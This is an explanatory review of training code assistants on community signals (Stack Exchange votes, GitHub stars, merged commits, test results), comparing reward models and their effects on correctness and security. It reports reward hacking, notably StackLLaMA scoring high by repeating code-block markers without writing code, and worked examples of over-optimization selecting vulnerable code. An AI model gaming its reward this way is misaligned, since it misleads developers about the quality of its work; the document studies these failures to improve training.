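Small gaps in the table mean little, because each figure comes from a single training run and HumanEval+ has only 164 problems. Solving three more of them raises the combined score by about a point. The datasets also differ in both prompts and labels, so a gap between rows can't be attributed to the labels alone. HH-RLHF covers general requests, so it is a poor substitute for skilled programmers' judgments of code. HelpSteer, another general dataset labeled by human annotators, raised the coding score to 46.5 under DPO with only 9,270 pairs.

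After DPO on the 500,000 Stack Exchange pairs, the assistant was worse at writing code, but its average across all the tests rose from 56.8 to 57.8, mainly because its truthfulness score rose from 56.6 to 67.4. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the votes helped.

Votes might still help when combined with other preference data. In 2023, Meta added public Stack Exchange comparisons to more than a million paid ones to train the reward models behind Llama 2, but the votes' contribution can't be isolated in a mixture like that. Stack Exchange also supplied about 23% of the pairs in the mixture that Ivison and colleagues compared with UltraFeedback alone. They trained reward models of two sizes on each dataset and used them to train assistants with PPO, either on UltraFeedback's prompts or on a selection with more mathematics and programming.

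| Size of reward model | Prompts | Coding score, UltraFeedback alone | Coding score, mixture with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | UltraFeedback | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| 13 billion | More math and code | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| 70 billion | UltraFeedback | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| 70 billion | More math and code | 48.4 | 44.9 |

The mixture led to a lower coding score in all four comparisons, and the gap was widest when the assistant was trained more on code. The mixture also contained other data, so the votes may not be the cause. With the mixture, the smaller reward model's accuracy on the "reasoning" section of RewardBench, which is mostly code, rose from 65.0% to 78.1%, but the assistant it trained still wrote slightly worse code. The larger reward model's accuracy on that section fell from 74.8% to 65.9%. The researchers suspect that noisy Stack Exchange data did more harm to the larger model because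 it had more capacity to fit that data.

That suspicion conflicts with the WorldPM results, in which the largest model learned the most about code from votes. WorldPM used far more pairs than Ivison and colleagues did, and it trained on the votes before any other labels, while they trained on everything at once. The order of training may matter more here than the number of pairs, but no experiment has varied the two separately.

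### Answers that resemble Stack Overflow posts

Two other studies trained assistants on Stack Overflow votes and reported gains, but neither ran any code. They mostly measured how closely the assistants' answers resembled answers people had posted.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk trained GPT Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Stack Overflow questions about using Python libraries. They report that it became comparable to a version with 2.7 billion parameters. However, the model did not learn to write better programs, since they had discarded every question and answer that contained a code block. They excluded these posts because they knew of no established way to measure the quality of generated code.

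The researchers first fine-tuned the small model on 6,946 training examples from the site, then trained it further with PPO, using a reward model that predicts an answer's scaled votes. Each model wrote ten answers to each of 1,000 newer questions, and the researchers compared the wording with that of the posted answers.

The larger model had no such training on the site, so the smaller one had an advantage in matching the site's style. Most of the smaller model's gain also came before training on votes. Its score on SacreBLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, rose from 0.0433 to 0.0484 with fine-tuning and then to 0.0489 with votes. Its score on Rouge 1, which counts matching single words, fell slightly with votes, from 0.1903 to 0.1884.

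The researchers also read the answers to 100 of the questions and marked each answer as useful or not. This is the study's only direct check of usefulness, and it leaves out the 2.7-billion-parameter model. They used the marks to compare six ways of ranking a model's ten answers. For each question, a ranking scores 1 if its top answer is useful, 1/2 if the first useful answer comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on.

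These marks also provide a rough check on the assistant. If training on votes had made useful answers more common, the first useful answer should have moved up the list under most rankings. Compared with fine-tuning alone, it moved down on average under five of the six rankings. The exception was the ranking by the reward model used to train the assistant. With only 100 questions, some of these changes may be due to chance, but they give no sign that the votes made the answers more useful.

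Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering*, kept the code. They built a dataset of 270,716 Python questions with at least two answers each and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama in two stages. A third step needs no training:

1. Fine-tune the model on accepted answers with more than 100 votes.
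2. Rank all the answers to each question, and train the model to make higher-ranked answers more likely than lower-ranked ones. The model also keeps learning to reproduce the top answer.
3. When the model answers a new question, show it a similar question with its answer.

The ranking is meant to combine the asker's choice, the voters' choices and the content of the answer. Each answer gets a score

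r = α₁s_q + α₂s_u + α₃s_l,

where the α's are weights. The voters' part, s_u, scales an answer's votes to lie between 0 and 1 within its question. A separate language model supplies the content part, s_l. The asker's part is

s_q = (v − v_a − m) / σ,

where v is the answer's net votes, v_a is the accepted answer's net votes, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the votes on that question.

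The asker's choice of accepted answer does not affect the ranking under this formula. For a given question, v_a, m and σ are the same for every answer, so s_q rises with the number of votes. In the earlier example, the accepted answer has 3 net votes and the other two have 40 and −2. Their values of s_q are about −0.73, 1.25 and −1.00, in the same order as their votes. If the asker had accepted the answer with 40 votes instead, all three values would drop by 1.98 and the order would stay the same. The method therefore ranks answers by votes, adjusted by a language model's assessment, and uses acceptance only in the first stage.

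On BLEU, another measure of matching sequences of words, the trained model scored 22.86, nearly double the original Code Llama's 11.86. But GPT-4 scored only 13.04, slightly below a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama at 13.56, so BLEU mostly measures how much an answer reads like Stack Overflow. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for usefulness, accuracy and similar qualities, the trained model averaged 7.54, barely above the original's 7.43.

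Even that small gain is doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to force pip, Python's package installer, to reinstall a package at its current version. The original model recommended the option "--force-reinstall", which does this. The trained model recommended "--upgrade", which does nothing if the package is already up to date, and added a setting that pip does not accept. GPT-4 gave the original model's answer 8 and the trained model's answer 10, though running the two commands would have shown that the original model's answer was better.

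Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, but this experiment can't show how much the votes contributed. Removing the second stage caused the largest drop in BLEU, from 22.86 to 14.62. That stage combines ranking with further training to reproduce the top answer, so the drop could come from either. Removing the voters' part of the ranking lowered BLEU only to 21.01, but the asker's part still ranked answers by votes. Three of the other figures reported for this version are identical to those of a different model, GPT-NeoX, in another table, which may be a copying error.

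### Optimizing a flawed score

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, released StackLLaMA to demonstrate reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Stack Exchange text, trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by votes, and then used PPO to train the assistant against that reward model. The researchers tell readers to evaluate any model they build this way, but they present StackLLaMA as a worked example and report no tests of its code. In the model card, *StackLLaMa*, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) warn that the model's answers may be wrong or misleading.

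The most useful result for this question is a failure reported in the post *StackLlama*. In rare cases, the reward jumped suddenly, and the output was mostly repetitions of the marker that opens and closes a block of code. *StackLlama* explains that answers with code usually rank higher on Stack Exchange than answers without it, and that the reward model had learned this pattern. Voters had good reason to prefer code, since it often makes an answer more helpful. But the reward model gave high scores to the markers themselves, so the assistant could earn a high reward without writing any code.

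Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's other reward model, which was trained on pairs, failed more severely. It matched the labels on 95% of validation pairs, but an assistant trained against it began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences, and its training never stabilized.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Only 1,804 of the pairs compared two answers that people had posted. In the other 6,872, the losing answer was written by the researchers' own fine-tuned model. If the validation pairs had the same mix, a reward model that could only recognize machine-written text would be right on about 79% of them, and guessing on the rest would bring it to about 90%. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes every answer, so telling human answers from machine answers no longer helps to separate good ones from bad ones.

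A reward model's test accuracy can mislead even when measured correctly. Kinds of mistakes that are rare in the test lower it only slightly, but they can dominate the results once a system selects outputs for high scores.

Suppose an assistant's responses to a request are broken 35% of the time, careful 60% of the time, and working but vulnerable 5% of the time. A reward model gives broken code 0 points, careful code 2 and vulnerable code 3, because voters liked how short the vulnerable code was. Among random pairs in which exactly one response is careful, the other is broken in 87.5% of cases, and the reward model correctly prefers the careful one. In the remaining 12.5%, the other response is vulnerable, and the reward model wrongly prefers it. The reward model is therefore 87.5% accurate on these pairs, which would please most developers.

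Best-of-N selection then gives these results:

| N | Passes ordinary tests | Careful | Vulnerable | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 87.8% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 1.85 |
| 4 | 98.5% | 80.0% | 18.5% | 2.16 |
| 8 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 33.7% | 2.34 |
| 16 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 2.56 |
| 32 | 100.0% | 19.4% | 80.6% | 2.81 |

Selecting from a few responses helps because it removes broken code. Beyond that, drawing more responses mainly makes it more likely that one of them is vulnerable, and the vulnerable one is always chosen. With 16 responses, the user is less likely to get careful code than with no selection at all. The average score and the share of code that passes the tests rise throughout, so a developer who watched only those two numbers would see steady progress. Researchers call this over-optimization.

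A much less accurate reward model could do better. One that always ranked vulnerable code last but guessed between careful and broken code would be right on 56% of the same pairs. Choosing from 16 responses, though, it would return careful code 63% of the time, against 44% for the more accurate model.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, and the penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far it goes. In theory, the assistant that strikes the best balance gives each response a probability proportional to

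(original probability) × e^(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. In this example, β = 1 gives 77% careful code and 17% vulnerable code. Lowering β to 0.25 gives 18% and 82%. A developer has to choose β without knowing where the reward model is wrong.

Ivison and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they weakened the penalty for assistants trained against UltraFeedback reward models, overall performance dropped considerably with the 13-billion-parameter reward model but less with the 70-billion-parameter one. They also trained one assistant for three passes over the prompts instead of one. Its results on the AI-judged AlpacaEval 2 kept improving, but its scores peaked after one pass on school mathematics and after about half a pass on following precise instructions.

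Those reward models learned from AI labels, so over-optimization is not unique to votes, and expert labels would not prevent it. Votes and expert labels differ in the kind of mistake an assistant can exploit. If experts overlook a vulnerability, a reward model trained on their labels may score code the same with or without it, and selection will then leave the vulnerability about as common as before. Votes do more harm if voters prefer the vulnerable version, because selection will then make it more common.

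A standard test for over-optimization, which Nathan Lambert describes in a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, would probably miss this. Researchers train two reward models on separate preference data, train the assistant against only one, and score its answers with both. If the first score keeps rising while the second stalls or falls, the assistant is exploiting quirks of the first reward model. But if both reward models learned from votes, both will have learned what most voters like, so in the example above both scores would rise as the code became less safe. To notice the problem, a developer would need a second judge that doesn't rely on votes, such as a security specialist or a vulnerability scanner.

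### Stars as a filter

Developers can also use a community signal before preference training, to choose the code a model is trained on. Earlier dataset builders had treated a project's GitHub stars as a sign of quality. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested this by training two 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript. They trained one on all the files in their dataset and the other only on files from projects with at least five stars.

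The model trained on starred projects did worse in all three languages. On HumanEval and MBPP, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts was 3 to 6 percentage points lower. It was also worse at filling in a missing line of code:

| Training files | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 61% | 42% |
| Projects with five or more stars | 54% | 57% | 37% |

The star filter removed more than 60% of the data, so the second model may have performed worse because it was trained on the same files repeatedly. Ben Allal and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, because the two models had already diverged early in training, when repetition should have had little effect.

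Unlike a vote on an answer, a star applies to a whole project. People may give one without having read the code, because a tool is useful or because they want to find it again. A model also needs variety in its training text, and filtering for popularity removes much of it. The result is therefore a good reason not to discard unstarred code, but it is weak evidence about whether stars could help to choose between two pieces of code that do the same job. The researchers did not check either model's output for vulnerabilities.

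### The missing comparison

Newer work has mostly moved away from using votes as preference labels. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), which describes the code model Ling-Coder-Lite, combined public preference datasets with questions that a language model wrote from code samples. Several models answered each question, a reward model ranked the answers, and the researchers dropped questions whose best answer scored too low. They then trained Ling-Coder-Lite with DPO on 1.4 million pairs. Its answers to open-ended requests improved considerably, but its results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Preference training may influence how a model answers more than whether its code works, regardless of who supplies the labels.

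*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) measures both correctness and security, which none of the studies on votes did. It compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce preferred code. Fine-tuning did better on most measures of correctness, and DPO made one small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, less accurate than it was before any of this training. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, wrote secure code 88.9% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 88.3% of the time when DPO followed. The study compares training methods, so it can't show whether voters or experts supply better labels.

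None of the experiments described here compares an assistant trained on votes with one trained on skilled programmers' labels for the same prompts, by both the tests their code passes and the vulnerabilities it contains. The gain reported for the Qwen assistant that used WorldPM doesn't provide this evidence either, because an AI judge scored its code.

Such an experiment looks affordable. Researchers could take 10,000 pairs of Stack Overflow answers that already have votes, have programmers judge the same pairs, and train several copies of one model on each set of labels. The judgments would cost about $61,000 at the $6.10 per pair estimated for CodePrefBench, though security specialists would charge several times more. If one assistant wrote vulnerable code 5% of the time and the other 8%, about 1,000 independent programs from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The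 researchers would need tasks where a vulnerable program can pass the ordinary tests, such as connecting to a server or storing a password, because short puzzles like those in HumanEval+ offer few opportunities to write insecure code.

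## Correcting votes, and using merged changes or tests instead

Some researchers have tried to correct votes before training on them, either by removing the effect of an answer's place on the page or by weakening the labels that come from close votes. Others have replaced votes with merged changes or test results, which depend less on what most voters knew.

### Estimating the vote on a neutral page

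The method in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025), CVA for short, estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had stood elsewhere on the page and its earlier votes had been evenly split. It models the probability that a vote is an upvote as

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D)).

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were upvotes, L is its length relative to the other answers, and D is its rank on the page, where 1 is the top. The researchers estimate λ, which measures herding, and β, which measures position bias, separately for each community.

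Suppose β is 2 and the other terms are zero. A vote is then an upvote 73% of the time if the answer is in first place and 60% of the time if the same answer is in fourth. An upvote in fourth place is less likely, so it is better evidence of quality. For the same reason, a vote against the majority counts for more than a vote that agrees with it.

The researchers fit the formula to the order in which votes arrived, then averaged the predicted votes over different ranks and different splits of earlier votes. In a made-up example, two answers each received three upvotes, one always in first place and the other always in second. CVA rated the second-place answer slightly higher, at 0.486 against 0.466.

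Nobody knows the true quality of real answers, so the researchers used two substitutes: the tone of the comments under each answer and a helpfulness rating from GPT-4o. They compared CVA's rankings with net votes and with an earlier correction method in the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. By each measure, CVA beat both in about three-quarters of the communities.

The gains were modest in absolute terms. For 2,445 Stack Overflow questions about React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.08 for net votes to 0.18 for CVA. If there are no ties, this means CVA put two answers in the same order as GPT-4o 59% of the time, compared with 54% for net votes. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in GPT-4o's ratings, since it rated the answers without running any code. It also read the comments, so its ratings are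 not independent of CVA.

CVA addresses position bias and herding, but only among people who voted. An excellent answer at the bottom of a long page may have a single upvote, and no reweighting can recover the votes of readers who never scrolled down to it. The method also assumes that nothing except length affects both an answer's standing on the page and how people vote on it.

More importantly, q is quality as voters see it. If programmers would upvote the trust-all code wherever it appeared on the page, CVA will give it a high q. Much of the noise from position already averages out over many questions, so the adjusted votes would probably help a reward model most by reducing its bias toward quick, early answers. The researchers only reranked answers and did not train a reward model on the adjusted votes, so the size of that gain is unknown.

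### Weaker labels for close votes

A preference pair usually records only which answer won, so a vote of 15 to 14 produces the same label as a vote of 101 to 9. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace the label with an estimated probability that people prefer the first answer:

p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two answers' votes and c is a constant, which they set to 1. For the vote of 15 to 14, p is 16/31, or about 52%. The model therefore learns that the two answers are almost equally good, where ordinary training would push their scores further and further apart.

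With c = 1, a reward model fits these targets exactly if it scores each answer at log(1 + v). This is the same logarithm that Askell and colleagues used, without the rounding, but here it determines how far apart the scores should be.

Cho and colleagues tested VPO on Reddit votes but ran no coding tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with DPO and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the model's answers to general requests before and after preference training. Ordinary DPO made the model worse, and GPT-4-Turbo preferred the newer answers only 32.7% of the time. When DPO used VPO's labels, it preferred them 55.4% of the time.

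Most of that improvement does not seem to depend on the vote counts. An existing method that softens every label by the same amount reached 52.1%. With a smaller model, ordinary DPO did no such damage, and VPO raised the figure only from 55.9% to 57.1%, a difference within the margin of error. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that reward models learned about as much from narrow margins as from wide ones.

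VPO reduces the influence of labels that one or two voters could have reversed. But it treats votes as if each voter had chosen independently between the two answers, so it counts an early lead that grew through herding as strong evidence. In the earlier pandas example, the old answer had 400 net votes and the newer one had 12. VPO would give the old answer a 97% probability of being preferred, although that answer's code no longer runs.

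Neither CVA nor VPO can add knowledge that the voters lacked. If most of them did not recognize the problem with the empty certificate checker, the adjusted votes will still favor that code, and the softened label will be weak only if the vote was close. To catch that kind of fault, a developer needs a signal from someone who noticed it.

### Learning from merged changes

A merged change can provide that signal. If a project ships the trust-all code and someone later replaces it with a proper certificate check, the two versions form a preference pair that favors the careful code, no matter how many people found the original convenient. This requires one contributor who understands the vulnerability and one maintainer who accepts the fix, whereas a vote favors the careful code only if most of the voters understand the vulnerability.

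The two versions also do the same job in the same program, and a small edit leaves fewer irrelevant differences for a reward model to learn from. Two answers on Stack Overflow can differ in length, age, style and audience as well as in security, and the model may learn any of these.

Paul and colleagues built both a benchmark and a training set for the Themis reward models from such edits. For the benchmark, they worked in five steps:

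1. Search GitHub's public archives for edits to a single file in openly licensed projects.
2. Use small classifiers to find edits that probably concern one of five qualities: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security.
3. Keep an edit only if it was part of a merged change and nobody later reverted it. The project must have at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.
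4. Have several language models check the purpose of each edit, and drop it if it has several purposes or none that is clear.
5. Have a model write a request that the code could plausibly answer.

The edited version becomes the chosen response and the earlier version the rejected one. No one was asked to compare the two for a dataset. Paul and colleagues treat the merge as implicit human approval and use language models to decide what the maintainers were approving.

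The training set has more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages. Many come from the same kind of search, but in other projects and before March 2019, so that no benchmark edit appears in training. The rest come from programming contests and from model-written answers with planted bugs. In about two-thirds of the training examples, the prompt names the one quality to judge.

The table gives the percentage of benchmark pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. A random choice would be right 50% of the time.

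| Reward model | Parameters | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B-RLHFLow | 72 billion | 86.0 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Athene-RM | 70 billion | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis-RM | 0.6 billion | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis-RM | 32 billion | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

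WorldPM, which was trained on about 15 million votes, was accurate on correctness but much less accurate on security. One would expect this if voters reward what they can observe. The smallest Themis model, with less than a hundredth of WorldPM's parameters, was worse on correctness but 19 percentage points better on security.

However, the table does not cleanly compare votes with merged changes. This version of WorldPM was trained further on a large collection of other preferences, so its security score does not show the effect of votes alone. Athene-RM and Skywork-Reward-V2 also beat it on security without Themis's data. The low score may therefore reflect a general lack of security examples in preference data as much as anything specific to votes.

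Themis also had an advantage on security. Of the benchmark's 991 security pairs, 769 came from the commit search described above, and another 173 came from CodePrefBench, where most models scored well on security. A model trained on edits from the same search could learn patterns that have little to do with security, such as the later version usually adding a check. Using different projects for training and testing prevents memorization, but the model could still learn these patterns. The correctness score is better evidence, because fewer than a fifth of the correctness pairs came from the search.

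Paul and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter versions on different parts of the data. The version trained only on correctness pairs was right on 75.6% of the security pairs, compared with 87.3% for the version trained only on security pairs and 93.3% for the version trained on everything. So adding security labels to correctness labels greatly improved accuracy on security, and labels for other qualities helped too. This is encouraging for correcting a vote-trained model with a modest number of security labels, although the experiment did not start from votes.

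A reward model that judges pairs well can still choose poorly from a longer list. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 solutions to each contest problem and measured how well each model brought fully correct solutions into its top ten. The largest Themis model scored between 97 and 99, depending on the programming language. WorldPM scored between 40 and 46, despite its 86% on correctness pairs. On pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to fool a judge, Themis was right 81% to 83% of the time and WorldPM 56% to 60%. Both tests cover only correctness, and neither involves training an assistant.

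### What a merge does and does not establish

When METR showed maintainers human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, they approved only 68%. This result probably overstates the noise in Themis's merge-based labels, because the maintainers had to decide whether each change was good enough to merge. A preference pair only requires that the code was better after the edit than before it, and a maintainer who wants more revisions may still agree that it was.

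Missing fixes are a harder problem, because Themis can learn about a vulnerability only if someone noticed and repaired it. A mistake that a whole community overlooks will appear in both the chosen and rejected versions of many pairs. Maintainers can also merge a fix that introduces a new vulnerability. Sorting the pairs by purpose limits some of the damage, because a pair about speed does not teach the model that the faster version is also more secure.

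Merged edits also go out of date. Themis's benchmark edits date from 2019 to early 2021, and its training edits are older, so neither covers libraries released since then. Newer merges would help, but AI agents now write many of the changes that projects receive, and METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift substantially as a result.

A developer might also want to use refused changes as the rejected responses. These are pull requests (proposals to merge a change) that someone closed without merging. Themis does not use them, and recent studies of AI-written pull requests suggest this was wise.

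In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 353 refused pull requests and looked for visible reasons:

| Reason | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's report that the change did not work | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate, a superseded change or inactivity | 31.2% |
| Unknown | 33.1% |

If the unknown cases split the same way as the known ones, about 53% of refusals reflect a technical failure. A dataset that marked every refused change as bad code would therefore record the wrong reason for nearly half of them.

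Many refusals come with no explanation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found no explanatory comment on 59 of 92 refused pull requests. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that most refusals of AI-written security-related changes came without feedback or because of inactivity.

The reasons people do give often have little to do with the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 refusals and found that 17% followed a failed build or test, while 4% concerned features the maintainers did not want. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 23 refusals followed a failure by the agent or its provider. One of these agents had reached its request limit. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) used 12 categories to describe why 326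 attempted fixes were not merged.

Some of these errors depend on who wrote the code, so they could do more than the limited harm of random errors. In the sample of 353, technical failures accounted for 48% of the rejections of code from OpenAI's Codex, but 24% of those from another agent, Devin. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) also found a few cases where code was rejected because AI had written it. If an agent's code has a recognizable style, a reward model could learn to penalize that style as well as the faults.

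### Stars that people buy

Themis uses stars only to decide which projects are reputable, but stars can mislead in that role too, because people sell them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched five and a half years of GitHub activity for two suspicious patterns. In one, an account stars a single project and then becomes inactive. In the other, a group of accounts repeatedly stars the same projects within the same short periods.

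They found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month but were concentrated in relatively few projects. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.7% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had run such a campaign.

Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, so even the smallest batch would exceed Themis's threshold of 15. But Themis also requires contributors and reported issues, and the suspicious accounts rarely did anything except give stars. Its edits also predate the growth in fake stars, which began in 2022 and surged in 2024. Most of the projects with fake-star campaigns were short-lived, and GitHub no longer hosts 90% of them. He et al. suspect that most of the deleted projects spread malware under names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency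 bots.

The danger is greater for a newer dataset that relies on stars alone. Filtering only by stars could let in deliberately harmful code, which is worse than an honest mistake. Star filtering might not be worth using even without cheating, since it made SantaCoder's training data less useful.

### What tests settle

Execution feedback avoids most of the problems with votes. A test's result doesn't depend on who wrote the program, where it appeared on a page or how many people liked it. A test can also run against the current version of a library, so it catches code that has stopped working. When a good test exists for the behavior that matters, there is little reason to judge that behavior by votes.

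A failed test is often more informative than a passed one. METR had maintainers review 31 AI-written changes, from 27 tasks, that had failed a benchmark's tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one task. But by METR's adjusted figure, the maintainers would have merged about half of the changes that passed.

That benchmark's creators had screened its tests by hand, and unscreened tests can be much worse. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct programs because they require details the task never mentions, and others check too little. Programmers wrote many of these tests to check one merged change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. A developer who takes both the code and the tests from merged changes can therefore reward a model for copying the original author's choices.

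Language models can write tests where none exist, but Paul and colleagues warn that many such methods check tests by seeing whether several models or programs agree, which can produce wrong tests. They also note that speed measurements are noisy unless the code runs in a tightly controlled environment. In languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, the compiler works on whole modules, so most code is hard to run in small pieces.

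### Reward models that learn from tests

A developer can also run tests once, train a reward model on the results, and use that model where there are no tests. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with 24,000 contest problems that had carefully checked tests. They trained a model to solve the problems and kept the programs it wrote during training. They then paired these programs to train the reward model. In each pair, the chosen program passed every test and the rejected program failed at least one.

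They also added pairs in which the rejected program was a solution to a different problem. These pairs teach relevance, which the reward model trained only on upvotes had not learned.

Two further rules protect the reward model during reinforcement learning. The system gives a reward of zero to any output that isn't a single block of syntactically valid code, and a reward above zero to any output that is. These rules would have stopped StackLLaMA from earning rewards by repeating the markers around a block of code.

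Zhu and colleagues then trained assistants on the 24,000 problems, using either the tests or a reward model to score each program. The table shows the average percentage of correct programs on four coding benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | 8-billion-parameter assistant | 14-billion-parameter assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.3 | 35.1 |
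| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

A reward model trained on test results can provide a better training signal than the tests themselves, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the model's finer scores. If all of an assistant's attempts at a hard problem fail, the tests give them all the same reward, and the assistant learns nothing from them. A reward model can give a higher score to the attempt that nearly worked.

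CodeScaler had an advantage here because it had learned from programs written for the same problems. When Zhu and colleagues trained assistants on two other sets of problems, its average lead over the tests was between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points.

This approach is attractive mainly because it can use problems without tests. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 such problems and trained the smaller assistant again. They report a gain of 14.6 points over the untrained model, but most of that came from the original 24,000 problems. The extra problems raised the average only from 38.6 to 39.6.

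The other reward models in the table show the risk of leaving the tests out. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a strong general reward model, but assistants trained against it did much worse than those trained on tests. In the larger experiment, the responses grew extremely long and training collapsed. AceCodeRM, a code reward model from 2025, was trained with a looser standard that counts a program as correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests. In the larger experiment, the assistant trained against it kept getting worse as training went on.

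The quality of the tests still matters after the reward model replaces them. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of CodeScaler on problems with automatically written tests. An assistant trained against that version solved 11.6% of problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 16.0% for one trained against the original. When the researchers loosened the pass mark, counting programs that passed more than 70% of the tests as correct, results improved on two contest benchmarks but fell on the other two, and the average dropped slightly.

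CodeScaler is also fast enough to use every time an assistant answers. Zhu and colleagues compared it with CURE, a 2025 method that generates and runs its own tests, for choosing among eight programs. The two performed about equally well, but CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem, compared with 3.2 for CURE.

None of this teaches a reward model about qualities the tests don't check. On the Themis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler was right on 87.4% of correctness pairs but only 73.3% of security pairs, slightly fewer than Skywork-Reward-V2. A program that accepts every certificate passes an ordinary test, so training on that test doesn't teach a reward model to score it lower.

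Developers can still use tests to filter out broken responses. In the earlier example, 35% of an assistant's responses were broken, 60% were careful, and 5% worked but were vulnerable. Choosing the best of 16 with a reward model that matched the voters' preferences returned vulnerable code 56% of the time. If the developer instead picks at random from the responses that pass the tests, the user gets careful code 92% of the time. Ranking those responses with the same reward model would return vulnerable code 56% of the time again. A second judge improves on the random choice only if it can detect something the tests don't check, as a security specialist or a reward model trained on security fixes might.
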